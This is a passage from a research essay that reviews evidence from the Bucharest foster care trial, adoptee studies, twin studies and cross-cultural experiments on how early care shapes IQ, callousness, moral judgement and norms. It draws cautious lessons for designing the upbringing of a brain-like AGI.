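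The evidence for a deadline is weaker than this suggests. The researchers also tried cut-offs of 20, 22, 26 and 28 months. At 42 months, the children who moved earlier did better with every cut-off. At 54 months, the difference was significant only with a cut-off of 24 or 26 months. Few children had moved before 18 months or after 28, so the study could not detect a deadline outside that range. The researchers thought it simpler to conclude that younger was better, without any particular cut-off. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a score about 0.85 points lower at 42 months. Humphreys and colleagues found a similar loss of 0.81 IQ points per month at age 18, though this was on the edge of statistical significance.

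Other outcomes gave different answers:

- **Brain activity:** King and colleagues found more alpha rhythm in children who had moved earlier, even though foster care had no effect on it on average.
- **Brain structure:** Between 9 and 16 years, parts of the cortex thinned faster in children who had moved before 24 months, according to Medical Xpress' *Early deprivation continues to affect brain development well into adolescence, researchers find* (2022). The cortex normally thins during adolescence.
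- **Psychiatric symptoms:** Earlier movers had fewer symptoms in early childhood, but not at 8 years or in adolescence.
- **Disinhibited social engagement:** *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites an earlier analysis in which symptoms fell more in children who had moved earlier. When King and colleagues pooled all the ages, they found no overall link between age at placement and psychiatric symptoms, and no sign that the link differed by type of symptom.
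- **Growth and irritability:** Neither body size nor irritability at 16 depended significantly on age at placement.

The imaging researchers used the same 24-month cutoff as the earlier work, so their result is not independent evidence that two years is the right cutoff.

For IQ, growth and brain activity combined, the advantage of moving early shrank as the children grew up, from 0.23 standard deviations at 42 months to 0.18 at 8 years and a non-significant 0.09 at 16. This fits a sensitive period better than a critical period in Knudsen's sense, which would leave a permanent loss. The fading may not apply to IQ alone, since Humphreys and colleagues still found a relationship between age at placement and IQ at 18. King and colleagues also warn against concluding that early placement is unimportant, because everyone in the foster group had moved by 33 months, which is early by most standards.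 The trial can't test the six-month step in the British data, because no child moved before that age.

### Age, time in the institution and time in a family

Even with randomisation, the trial could not separate the age at which deprivation ended from how long it lasted, a problem Ho and King described. The children had all entered institutions at or shortly after birth, so a child who moved to foster care at 24 months had also spent about 24 months in an institution. A child who moved at 12 months had spent half as long there and, by any age from two onwards, a year longer with a foster family. Age at the move, time in the institution or time in foster care could each explain why the earlier movers did better.

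The researchers tried to hold time in foster care roughly constant. They compared 14 children placed at 12 months on average with 47 placed at about 27 months, and tested the first group a year younger so that both had spent 16 to 18 months in foster care. The earlier group scored 89.6 and the later group 83.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have separated the effect of age at placement from that of time in the institution.

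The children's later moves weakened the link between age at placement and total time in institutions, but the researchers didn't control those moves. Niu and colleagues found that irritability at 16 rose with the share of childhood spent in an institution and levelled off as that share approached 100%. Within the foster group, irritability did not depend on age at placement. This suggests that total exposure matters more for irritability than an early window, but irritable children may have spent longer in institutions because they were harder to place with families.

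### Staying with the same family

By the last follow-up, 37 of the 65 foster children in King and colleagues' analysis no longer lived with their original foster family. Those who had stayed and those who had moved did not differ noticeably in early childhood or at 8 years, but by adolescence those who had stayed were 0.37 standard deviations ahead on IQ, growth and brain activity combined, and their symptoms were 0.25 standard deviations lower. Stability therefore mattered more as the children got older, and age at placement mattered less.

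This could mean that losing a foster family did harm, or that children with more problems were more likely to lose one. King and colleagues found that the two groups had been similar in symptoms, IQ and size at the start of the study, which makes the second explanation less likely, though difficulties that strained the family could have developed later. Humphreys and colleagues note that a low IQ may itself put a placement at risk. Niu and colleagues found that adolescents who had stayed with their foster family were less irritable than those who had moved (1.76 compared with 3.25), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Irritability was more clearly related to whether an adolescent currently lived with any family.

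Humphreys and colleagues suggest that the environment's effects on cognitive ability accumulate throughout childhood, so the benefits of good early care last only if later care is also good. Comparing the British adoptees with the Bucharest foster children offers some indirect support. The adoptees had stable homes and their early IQ deficits mostly disappeared, whereas the foster children had an average IQ of 73.5 at 18, and more than half had changed families. However, the two groups also differed in schools, family wealth and much else.

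A brain-like AGI that kept learning after deployment might have a similar problem. If the trial's correlations with stability are causal, a good early environment would improve its prospects but would not protect it from what it learned later.

### The gap that remained

The children placed in foster care did not catch up with those who had always lived with their parents. The table gives each group's average scores on three measures.

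| | Care as usual | Foster care | Never institutionalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ at 18 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |
| Irritability at 16 (0 to 12, lower is better) | 3.82 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Secure-base knowledge at 16 (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.79 | 4.15 |

Foster care closed about 30% of the IQ gap, leaving more than 21 points. It closed nearly half of the gap in irritability and about a third of the much smaller gap in secure-base knowledge, though the gain in secure-base knowledge may be due to chance. The IQ scores may be slightly too high, because Humphreys and colleagues compared the 18-year-olds with norms for 16-year-olds and let supplementary tests replace some of the participants' worst results.

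Low-quality foster care doesn't seem to explain why so much of the gap remained. In Hare and colleagues' ratings at 54 months, the foster families scored close to the families of never-institutionalised children and far above the care-as-usual group. By age 12, the foster group's care had fallen further behind that of the never-institutionalised children, which fits the breakdown of placements.

Some of the remaining gap probably reflects differences that existed before any child entered an institution, rather than lasting damage from deprivation. The trial cannot show how much, because the researchers could randomly assign children to leave an institution, but not to enter one. The institutionalised children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth on average than the never-institutionalised children, and their mothers may have had poorer food and medical care during pregnancy. Humphreys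 and colleagues therefore call the never-institutionalised children a comparison group, not a control group.

### Which part of family care did the work

Moving to a foster family changed almost everything about a child's life, including the number of adults, the amount of conversation, the food, the toys and later the school. Humphreys and colleagues tested which of the early changes could statistically account for the foster group's higher IQ at 18.

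The researchers filmed each child with a preferred caregiver at 30 and 42 months and rated how sensitive, stimulating and warm the caregiver was. This rating accounted for 49% of foster care's effect on IQ. The security of the child's attachment at 42 months accounted for 71%. Height, weight, head size, motor development and the hormonal response to stress did not account for a significant share. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because better care went with more secure attachment, so their shares overlap.

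The results favour relationships over physical growth as the explanation, and Humphreys and colleagues suspect that emotional security mattered more than mental stimulation. But nobody randomised the quality of care, so a livelier toddler might have drawn more warmth from a foster mother and also had a higher IQ later. The researchers also could not rule out effects of diet, school or neighbourhood. Niu and colleagues add that the trial cannot separate the benefit of joining a family from the benefit of leaving an institution, because the foster children did both at once.

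Separating the effects of each part of foster care would have required more groups, such as children who stayed in an institution with one dependable caregiver each, or children who joined foster families without the social workers' support. With only two groups, the trial supports giving young children early, committed family care as a whole, but an engineer could not tell from it which parts an artificial learner would need.

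The researchers also scored callous-unemotional traits, which are closer to values than any of the outcomes above.

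## Direct measurements of empathy, callousness and moral judgement

A child who walks past a crying classmate may not care, may not have noticed, or may care but not know what to do. Observers often cannot tell which, but the difference matters for an AGI meant to have human kindness. An AGI that misread people might learn to read them better, but one that read them well and did not care would be like the high-functioning sociopaths in Byrnes's example. Researchers have mostly used one questionnaire to measure deprived children's concern for others.

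### How callousness is scored

The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits contains 24 statements, which a parent, a teacher or the young person rates from 0 (not at all true) to 3 (definitely true). *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* gives "I do not care who I hurt to get what I want" as an example. The total score ranges from 0 to 72. Researchers also divide the inventory into callousness, uncaring and unemotional subscales.

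The unemotional subscale fits poorly with the others. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012, *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*) found a correlation of 0.75 between parents' scores for callousness and uncaring in the English and Romanian Adoptees study, but only 0.33 between callousness and unemotional. Colins, Andershed and colleagues (2015, *Psychometric Properties of the Original and Short Form of the Inventory*) found generally weak evidence that the questionnaire was valid among 191 detained girls, which they attributed mainly to the unemotional subscale. The poor fit is not surprising, since people can hide their feelings and still care a great deal. Another statement on the questionnaire is about effort at school, so a reserved child who dislikes schoolwork will score some points without being unkind to anyone.

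Raters may also slant their answers to make a good impression. *The INventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Antisocial Behavior (INCA) for Young People* (Morales-Vives, Cosi and colleagues, 2019) introduces a replacement questionnaire that corrects for this.

It is also unclear what counts as a high score. Pierre Herpers and colleagues, who studied 979 young people referred to a psychiatric clinic, noted that nobody had settled whether callous children are a distinct category or one end of a continuous range. If it is a range, any cut-off is partly a matter of convention. In 2021, researchers proposed cut-offs for this questionnaire of 21 for parents' ratings, 24 for young people's own and 35 for teachers'. The studies of Romanian children came earlier and had to choose their own cut-offs.

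### The Bucharest children at age 12

The Bucharest trial offers the only randomised evidence on whether better early care makes deprived children less callous. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports callous-unemotional trait scores at about age twelve and three-quarters for 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children with an institutional history scored significantly higher on average.

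Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* that the foster and care-as-usual groups did not differ significantly in their average callousness/unemotionality scores. But children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's mean.

Both results could be true. Foster care might do little for most children and still protect the few who would otherwise have become very callous. But a cut-off that high picks out very few people. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 2% of children would pass it, or three of the 145. The real number was probably higher, because questionnaires about problems usually produce a long tail of high scores, but must still have been small. If seven children in one group and one in an equally large group passed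 the cut-off, the ratio would be 7. It would fall to 3.5 if one more child in the second group had scored a few points higher.

The choice of cut-off could also matter. The average Bucharest child with an institutional history scored above the parent cut-off proposed in 2021, which would have classed a large share of these children as callous instead of a handful. The two scoring methods also disagreed in the comparison with never-institutionalised children, but in the opposite direction. Institutional history predicted higher scores, but not a greater chance of passing the cut-off. The 7.2-fold difference is weak evidence by itself, and would be more convincing if it held at several cut-offs.

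The result for boys is somewhat stronger. Boys assigned to foster care had significantly lower scores than boys assigned to care as usual, while the effect in girls was weaker. Boys' scores may have had more room to drop, since boys scored higher than girls on a similar measure in a large Spanish sample that Pasalich and colleagues cite. But the boys were only part of a group of 95, and a difference that appears in one sex but not overall is more likely to be a chance finding than one that appears in the whole group.

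Caregivers filled in the questionnaire, so some of the difference could come from foster parents rating their own children more favourably. The same is true of the trial's other symptom scores.

Humphreys and colleagues then asked which part of foster care might explain the boys' lower scores. This time they rated the early caregivers' responsiveness to distress separately from their warmth. Responsiveness to distress at 42 months accounted statistically for part of foster care's effect, but warmth did not. The distinction is sensible because a caregiver can be affectionate with a contented toddler and still fail to respond when the child is hurt or frightened. Harlow's cloth mothers were similar in that an infant could cling to them, but they never reacted to its distress.

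If the finding is right, a child may learn to respond to suffering partly from how others respond to its own. But as with the IQ results, nobody randomised how caregivers behaved. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* presents the result as showing that responsive care prevents boys from becoming callous, which is a stronger claim than a mediation analysis in a subgroup can support. Its title also goes too far, because callous-unemotional traits in childhood can change and do not necessarily lead to psychopathy, as Pasalich and colleagues stress.

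### Callousness in the Romanian adoptees

Kumsta and colleagues mailed the same questionnaire to the adoptees' families shortly after the assessments at age 15 and received usable data from 135 parents and 117 young people. Parents gave the young people an average score of 26, and the young people gave themselves 20. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.57, so parents and children often disagreed about how callous the young person was.

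Among adoptees with at least six months of deprivation, parents rated those with quasi-autism, disinhibition, attention problems or cognitive impairment as more callous than those without these problems. The adoptees' own ratings showed no such difference. Perhaps the young people did not recognise their own coldness, or did not want to admit it. But parents may also have mistaken a flat expression or a badly timed remark for lack of concern, especially in a child with autistic features.

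Longer stays in an institution were not clearly associated with more callousness. Kumsta and colleagues classed the top fifth of the sample as highly callous and found no significant difference between this group and the rest in time spent in institutions, although the difference was close to significant (P = 0.08). Because they defined the group this way, the study cannot show whether callousness was unusually common. The highly callous group did have a lower average IQ (89, compared with 98) and more ADHD.

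According to parents' ratings, 19 of the 22 adolescents with high callousness scores and a full psychiatric assessment did not have conduct disorder, the diagnosis for persistent aggression, dishonesty or rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues concluded that callousness and antisocial behaviour can occur separately. In a survey of British children that they cite, about three-quarters of the highly callous children also had no conduct disorder.

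The adoptees are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Only seven of the 120 had conduct disorder, so most people in any group of them would be free of it. Three of the seven were in the highly callous group, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The sample was too small to show that callousness and conduct disorder were unrelated. Kumsta and colleagues also suggest that stable adoptive homes may have kept callous traits from turning into bad behaviour. If so, a test of conduct would miss some people who do not care about others. Evaluators of an AI would face the same problem if they judged its values only by how it behaved in a supportive and closely supervised setting.

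Among adult adoptees who had spent over six months in an institution, those who were still too familiar with strangers scored higher for callousness than those who were not. Friendliness towards strangers can therefore go with little concern for others. However, this finding also relies on parents' ratings, and parents who are worried about one aspect of their child's behaviour may judge the rest more harshly.

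### Children in care more generally

Pasalich and colleagues searched for every study of callous or psychopathic traits in people who had lived in foster care, residential homes or institutions. They found 22, published between 2004 and 2022, and concluded that these people are more callous on average than others. Seven came from the two Romanian projects. Most of the rest concerned foster care in richer countries, where children usually enter care because of maltreatment. Some of the samples were young offenders.

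The studies seldom measured callousness before the child entered care, so they cannot show that care or separation caused it. Causation could also run the other way, because a callous, aggressive child is harder to look after and more likely to lose a placement. Few studies adjusted for other behaviour problems. Scoping reviews aim to map a field and usually do not grade studies by quality, and Pasalich and colleagues did not do so. Their conclusion therefore summarises what researchers have reported and gives weaker studies as much weight as stronger ones.

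The two studies that measured time in care, one of them by Kumsta and colleagues, found no significant association between its length and callousness. An association would be expected if care itself made children callous. Pasalich and colleagues suggest that the quality of care may matter more than its length. In indirect support of this, one study found that adolescents who were securely attached to their foster carers were less callous than those who were not.

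Another study, of Canadian women who had been in foster care, found that those with many psychopathic traits were more likely to have had an abusive father. Parental neglect, by contrast, predicted few such traits. This resembles Ho and King's distinction between threat and deprivation and may suggest that abuse fosters callousness more than neglect does, but the study compared the women on 331 variables, so some strong associations would have appeared by chance.

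The review found only one other trial, in which adolescents in foster care took a six-week course of compassion training. Their self-rated callousness improved no more than that of adolescents on a waiting list. The parents' ratings after the course were lost through a data collection error.

### Two ways to become callous

Two people with the same callousness score may have it for different reasons. Researchers describe a primary variant, in which a person has a weak emotional response, largely for genetic reasons, and a secondary variant, in which the person reacts strongly but has learned to shut feelings off after abuse, neglect or violence. To tell the variants apart, they also measure anxiety or trauma and look for clusters in the scores. People with the secondary variant tend to have more depression, traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. A meta-analysis that Pasalich and colleagues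 cite found a stronger link between maltreatment and callousness among people with high anxiety, which fits the theory.

In Byrnes's terms, the primary variant would mean that the innate reaction to other people's feelings is faulty, and the secondary variant would mean that the reaction works but the person has learned to suppress it. Copying a healthy person's drives might prevent the primary kind but not the secondary kind, which would come from experience even with the drives intact. A child in a bad environment would be correct to learn suppression, since feeling distress does little good when nobody responds to it. This may be why responsiveness to distress mattered more than warmth in Bucharest.

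The evidence is mixed on whether callousness in deprived children is always secondary. In a sample of American adolescents in foster care, those who rated themselves as more callous were also lonelier and less hopeful, as the theory predicts. But among the Romanian adoptees, highly callous adolescents had no more anxiety or depression than the others at 15. Kumsta and colleagues thought that genes were unlikely to explain much of the callousness in their sample, but they had no data to test this.

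### Judging accidents

Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018) tested whether deprived children judge right and wrong differently, which is a separate question from whether they are callous. Their study, *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, compared 35 boys aged 12 to 19 in an institution in Cali, Colombia, with 22 boys from the same district who lived with their families.

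The boys read 24 short stories and rated what the main character did from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). The stories varied in whether the character expected to cause harm and whether harm occurred, which gave four kinds of story: harmless acts, intentional harm, failed attempts to harm, and accidents.

The two groups gave similar ratings to three of these, but the institutionalised boys judged accidents less permissible. Boys living with their families thought a failed attempt to hurt someone was worse than an accident that did hurt someone, while the institutionalised boys thought the accident was worse.

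In a second task, the boys watched sequences of pictures in which one person hurt another on purpose or by accident. The institutionalised boys wanted more punishment for the accidents than the other boys did, but they reported feeling just as sorry for the victims and just as upset by what they saw.

Baez and colleagues think that the boys had trouble working out what other people were thinking. On a test of judging what people think or feel from photographs of their eyes, the institutionalised boys averaged 7.8 correct answers out of 17 and the others 10.1. Guessing would give about four. Boys with lower scores judged accidents more harshly. The institutionalised boys' judgements resembled those of younger children, who also judge by outcomes and learn to excuse accidents between about five and 11.

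However, living in the institution still predicted harsher judgements after controlling for mind-reading, self-control and working memory. Another explanation is that many of these boys came from homes where adults hurt them, and they may have learned that people get punished for accidents whatever they meant. The eyes test also partly measures emotion recognition.

The harshness is nonetheless quite unlike callousness. Research that Baez and colleagues cite found that people with psychopathy judge accidental harm more leniently than other people do. The institutionalised boys judged it too harshly, because they took the victim's harm seriously and gave too little weight to the innocent intention.

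The study provides little evidence about infancy, because the boys entered the institution at ten and a half on average. They had often already lived through extreme poverty, neglect or abuse. Their difficulties could have come from any of these experiences, and the result might not hold for children who spend their first two years in an institution and then join a family.

### Trust in strangers

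Economists and psychologists often measure trust with a game. One player, the investor, can keep some money or hand it to a partner, who receives a multiplied amount and decides whether to share it. *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used this game with 31 adults in central China, mostly in their mid-twenties, who had lost one or both parents to AIDS as children, and 32 others from the same villages.

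Before the trust game, everyone played a computer game of catch with two supposed partners. In half of the sessions, the partners soon stopped throwing the ball to the participant. The researchers expected this exclusion to reduce trust. Each participant then played about 150 rounds as the investor, deciding whether to keep 10 points or hand them to a partner. The partner was simulated by a computer, which shared fairly half of the time and kept everything the other half.

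| | Left out of the ball game | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | 75.5% | 64.2% |
| Not orphaned | 57.7% | 55.8% |

The table gives the share of rounds in which participants trusted the partner. The orphaned adults trusted more than the others, and most of all after exclusion, perhaps because they wanted to win back people who had rejected them. Trusting did not lower their average earnings, because an investor who handed over 10 points had an equal chance of getting back 20 or nothing. The game therefore cannot distinguish trust from a taste for gambling.

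This result somewhat resembles the adoptees' overfriendliness with strangers, but the two groups' histories are very different. These participants had lost parents to illness, and some had grown up with relatives instead of in an institution. A game like this also measures what people expect from others. Participants never played the partner, whose decision whether to share would have revealed more about fairness.

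### Kindness after a bad start

Several studies have found normal or even unusually high concern for others after a hard childhood. *Early adversity predicts adoptees' enduring emotional and behavioral problems in childhood* (Paine, Fahey and colleagues, 2020) followed 96 children in Wales whom social services had placed with adoptive families at an average age of two years and four months. The adoptive parents filled in a standard questionnaire, which included a 0-to-10 scale for kind and helpful behaviour, about five months after the placement and again at intervals up to four years.

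The average kindness score rose from 6.6 to 7.6 over that time, but children tend to become more considerate as they grow up, and the study had no comparison group to show how much of the rise was due to age. About 30% of the families had also dropped out by the last round. Emotional and behaviour problems stayed higher than other children's. Children who had experienced more types of abuse, neglect and family trouble had more of these problems but were no less kind, so early adversity can leave a child anxious or disruptive without making them uncaring. About two in five of the children had left their birth parents at birth, so many had suffered much less than the Romanian children.

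Rohner, Salas Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*, interviewed 29 Irish people aged 50 to 77 who had suffered abuse or neglect as children, 17 of them in institutions and the rest in their families. People in both groups described greater empathy for others who suffered and a wish to make life better for them, which psychologists call altruism born of suffering. Those abused in their families also described exhaustion from caring for others, while those abused in institutions described rejecting the social values that had allowed the abuse.

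Interviews with volunteers cannot show how common this is, since people who had become bitter or indifferent may have been less likely to answer an advertisement. Larger surveys cited by Rohner and colleagues had conflicting results. Among 1,528 American undergraduates, those who had lived through more traumas helped and volunteered more, but a study of 673 young adults linked childhood adversity to weaker altruistic attitudes. Memory may also matter, because someone abused at nine can reflect on it and decide to treat others differently, while someone neglected only in infancy won't remember the neglect.

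### Values and social skill

The evidence that early deprivation damages social skill is stronger than the evidence that it makes people care less. Problems with friendship, conversation and working out what other people are thinking appear in interviews, questionnaires and performance tests. The evidence for reduced concern comes mostly from ratings by parents and caregivers, who can mistake awkwardness for indifference. It is weaker when the young people rate themselves or report how sorry they feel for a victim. The foster care result in boys is the best evidence that early care affects concern itself, but it needs replication.

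These results are mildly reassuring for the proposal to give an AGI human social instincts, because a clumsy person with good intentions is much less worrying than a skilful one without them. They may also be misleading, because none of the deprived groups was tested on what they would give up to help a stranger when nobody was watching, and people can report sympathy without giving up anything. A better test would let participants notice that someone needs help, explain the need to anyone who missed it so that researchers don't mistake a failure to understand for a failure to care, and then make helping require a sacrifice.

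## Differences in upbringing outside institutions

Childhoods outside institutions still differ a great deal. Some parents are strict and others lenient, some read to their children every night, and some divorce. People choosing a childhood for a brain-like AGI would want to know which of these differences have little effect on how children turn out as adults. Behaviour geneticists, who research why people differ, have investigated this mainly by studying twins and adopted children.

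### Estimating the effect of a shared home

Behaviour geneticists use "shared environment" to mean the influences that make children raised together more alike, which can include the parents' income, rules and temper, the neighbourhood and the school. To estimate its effect, they divide the variation in a trait across a population into three parts. A is the part due to genes whose effects add up, C (for "common") is the shared environment, and E is everything that makes siblings differ despite growing up in the same home, including luck, illness and measurement error.

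Identical twins have the same genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in one home. The correlation between identical twins should therefore be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be half of A, plus C. Doubling the fraternal correlation and subtracting the identical one removes the genes and leaves C:

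shared environment = (2 × fraternal-twin correlation) − identical-twin correlation

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on a test of sociability and fraternal twins at 0.25. The shared environment then accounts for 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0 of the variation, genes account for half, and E (the nonshared environment and measurement error) accounts for the other half. If the fraternal twins had correlated at 0.35, the shared environment would have accounted for 0.20 and genes for 0.30.

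Real results for personality look much like the first example. *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 50 years of twin studies covering more than 14 million pairs, many of which took part in more than one study. In 1,774 analyses of temperament and personality, genes accounted for about half of the variation and the shared environment for little or none. Twin studies have also found only weak effects of the shared environment on attachment styles, although the Bucharest trial found that foster care made young children more securely attached.

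Antisocial behaviour is closer to values, and the home seems to matter more for it. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior* (Rhee and Waldman, 2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed 16% of the variation to the shared environment, with a smaller share in adults than in children. Because variance is a squared quantity, the effect is larger than 16% suggests. If two homes differed by one standard deviation in whatever matters for antisocial behaviour, the children would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

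### Problems with the estimates

The formula depends on several assumptions, which Byrnes reviews in *Heritability*. Critics often object that parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make genes look more important than they are. Studies of families where the parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have suggest that this problem is not serious. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and inflates C.

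Combinations of genes cause an error in the opposite direction. Fraternal twins share half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes, so a trait that depends on particular combinations will be much less similar in fraternal twins than in identical ones. If the correlations were 0.20 and 0.50, the formula would give an impossible shared environment of −0.10. Some researchers set such results to zero. Byrnes thinks these combinations matter a great deal for personality and mental health, so an estimate near zero from twins alone could hide a real effect of the home.

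Adoption studies avoid this problem. Adoptive siblings share a home but no more genes than strangers, so any resemblance between them directly estimates the effect of the shared environment. As adults, they hardly resemble each other in personality. These studies have faults too, because agencies do not place babies at random and rarely place them in very poor or violent homes. But the two methods mostly agree despite having different weaknesses.

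Even a perfect estimate of zero would not show that parents have no effect. If a divorce makes one child withdrawn and the other more outgoing, the siblings become less alike and the formula counts the effect under E. Researchers have looked for such effects by measuring differences in how parents, friends and teachers treat siblings. Byrnes cites a 2000 review that found none of the measured differences had an effect distinguishable from zero. Much of E is probably measurement error and chance, such as one twin making a friend who later finds them a job.

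### What nearly every child receives

Twin studies explain differences between people, so they cannot detect the effect of something that everyone gets. Almost every child in these studies had at least one adult who fed them, talked to them and came when they cried. Even if that care is indispensable, it contributes nothing to the differences between them. Likewise, genes give nearly everyone two arms, but most differences in the number of arms come from accidents.

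Twin studies can miss a severe harm if it affects few children. At 18, the Bucharest children who received care as usual scored about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, below the never-institutionalised children. If deprivation caused a loss of this size in one child in a thousand, it would account for roughly 0.4% of the variation in IQ across the whole population, too little for a twin study to detect. If it caused the same loss in one child in ten, it would account for about a quarter.

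The developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr turned this reasoning into a general theory. In 1983, she and Richard Weinberg called most differences between homes "functionally equivalent", meaning that children develop about equally well in any of these homes. In an address published in 1992, she argued that a child needs an "average expectable environment", a phrase from the psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann. For an infant, this means protective adults and a surrounding social group. Older children also need a supportive family, other children, and opportunities to learn what adults do. Within the normal range, she thought, differences between children come mostly from their genes, partly because children choose and shape their own experiences. Greenough's idea that the brain has evolved to expect certain experiences is similar, although he was writing mainly about vision.

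Whitehurst (2018), writing for the Brookings Institution, proposes a similar "good-enough model", in which humans evolved to develop normally in a wide range of environments. He contrasts it with the assumption behind universal preschool that intensive early programmes benefit children of every social class.

Scarr's critics objected to the theory and to its likely effects. Diana Baumrind replied in *The Average Expectable Environment Is Not Good Enough* (1993) that Scarr had not defined a normal environment, and that parents who believed they made little difference might take less responsibility for their children. Jacquelyne Faye Jackson worried about what the theory implied for programmes to help African American children. The psychologist Bronfenbrenner (1994) described the criticism of the genetic model as scientific, social and ethical, but granted that the model had made important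 contributions. He proposed that genetic potential needs regular, increasingly complex interaction with other people to develop. If so, better surroundings might make genes look more important, because more children would reach their potential.

Baumrind's point about definitions is the most damaging to Scarr's claim. If the normal range means every environment that does no lasting harm, the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires setting the limits of the range in advance. The Romanian institutions were clearly outside the range, but we cannot tell from twin studies how much better they would have had to be to fall within it. An engineer would need to know this, because the average expectable environment is the part of childhood that a design could not leave out.

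Byrnes accepts the rule that parents have little effect on adult personality, intelligence and mental health, but only within the range of common middle-class practices. It doesn't hold for poverty, since children adopted from poor countries into rich ones have higher IQs as adults. He also thinks that extreme abuse or neglect probably leaves lasting effects. The rule also doesn't cover upbringings too new or too rare to appear in the data, which would include any childhood designed for a machine. He gives the example of a child whose father is David Burns, a well-known cognitive therapist. Such a child might learn to manage their emotions unusually well and be less prone to depression for life, but there are too few such fathers for a twin study to detect the effect.

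### Religion, party and accent

Some adult characteristics depend heavily on the home or the neighbourhood. Byrnes cites studies that found the shared environment strongly affects people's religion and the political party they identify with. But the home had little effect on how liberal or conservative people were overall. Childhood seems to determine which group someone joins, while genes have more influence on how liberal or conservative they are within it. Regional accents also come from childhood surroundings, probably more from friends than from parents. The home also affects whether people attend college, partly because they usually decide while living with their parents, who may be paying.

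He explains the pattern by whether people would discover an option on their own. By adulthood, a person has lived about 200,000 hours and will have tried being dishonest, vain or kind, and kept whatever suited them. But they may never hear of a particular hobby or small town unless someone introduces them to it. His example is Churubusco, Indiana. A child who grows up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, simply because they know the place and what life there is like.

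The claim that upbringing has little influence on basic social motives may be too strong. The shared environment accounted for some of the variation in antisocial behaviour, and a child who tries being dishonest learns different lessons depending on whether the people nearby punish or admire it. Families in the same twin study usually live in the same country and mostly agree about stealing and sharing. These common standards, like the presence of a caregiver, could have large effects that a twin study would not detect. Researchers have to compare societies to measure how much the standards matter.

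### Learning what counts as fair

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested children aged four to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided sweets between two children. One child could accept or reject the division, and if they rejected it, neither child got anything. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies would give up their own sweet to stop the other child from getting more. Older children also rejected divisions that favoured themselves, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

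Children almost everywhere seem to come to resent getting less than others, but they become uncomfortable with getting more only in some places. Most people would call only the discomfort a value, since refusing to be worse off also serves a child's own interests.

*Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar divergence in sharing. The researchers tested children in six societies, from Los Angeles to groups of foragers, by letting them choose between one reward each for themselves and a peer, or two for themselves. Young children made similar choices in all six societies, but from middle childhood their choices moved towards those of the adults in their own society.

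*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports that in eight societies, adults' generosity depended on what others in their society considered correct. In middle childhood, children became more responsive when researchers gave them information about which choice was right. This change was much the same in all eight societies, and it came at about the age when children's sharing began to differ between them.

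These studies suggest that children everywhere develop a readiness to follow norms, and that the people around them supply the norms. An engineer who specified only the readiness could not predict whether the resulting system would refuse an unfair advantage. The evidence is limited because societies also differ in wealth, schooling and familiarity with experimenters, and a game with sweets involves very small stakes. The differences would have been harder to attribute to learning if they had already been present in toddlers. The studies also show that children can adopt a selfish norm as easily as a generous one, which resembles the problem of a child who learns accurately from a bad environment.

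### Childhood companions and the sense of kinship

Upbringing may also determine which people a drive applies to. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with each other. This aversion would prevent inbreeding without any need to detect genetic relatedness, since the children someone grows up with are usually their siblings. If he was right, the drive uses childhood co-residence as its input, much as imprinting in goslings uses whatever large object is nearby.

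Israeli kibbutzim seemed to provide a test because these collective farms raised children in groups of the same age, who ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for only a few hours each afternoon. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) recounts the best-known study, in which Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher concluded that a process he called negative imprinting is complete by age six.

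However, marriage is a poor measure of attraction. Most young people from kibbutzim went into the army, where they met many other possible partners. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis of Shepher's data which found that marriages within groups were about as common as expected given the alternatives. He also cites several earlier studies reporting that kibbutzim discouraged romance within the group, although Shepher claimed that parents welcomed it.

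Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in the communal system for at least their first six years. A third reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, another fifth reported moderate attraction, and only two people reported aversion. Yet just three had had consensual sex with someone from their group. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and about a third mentioned messages that such relationships were wrong. One woman remembered feeling that she and a classmate would have disabled children, a fear she must have picked up from the people around her.

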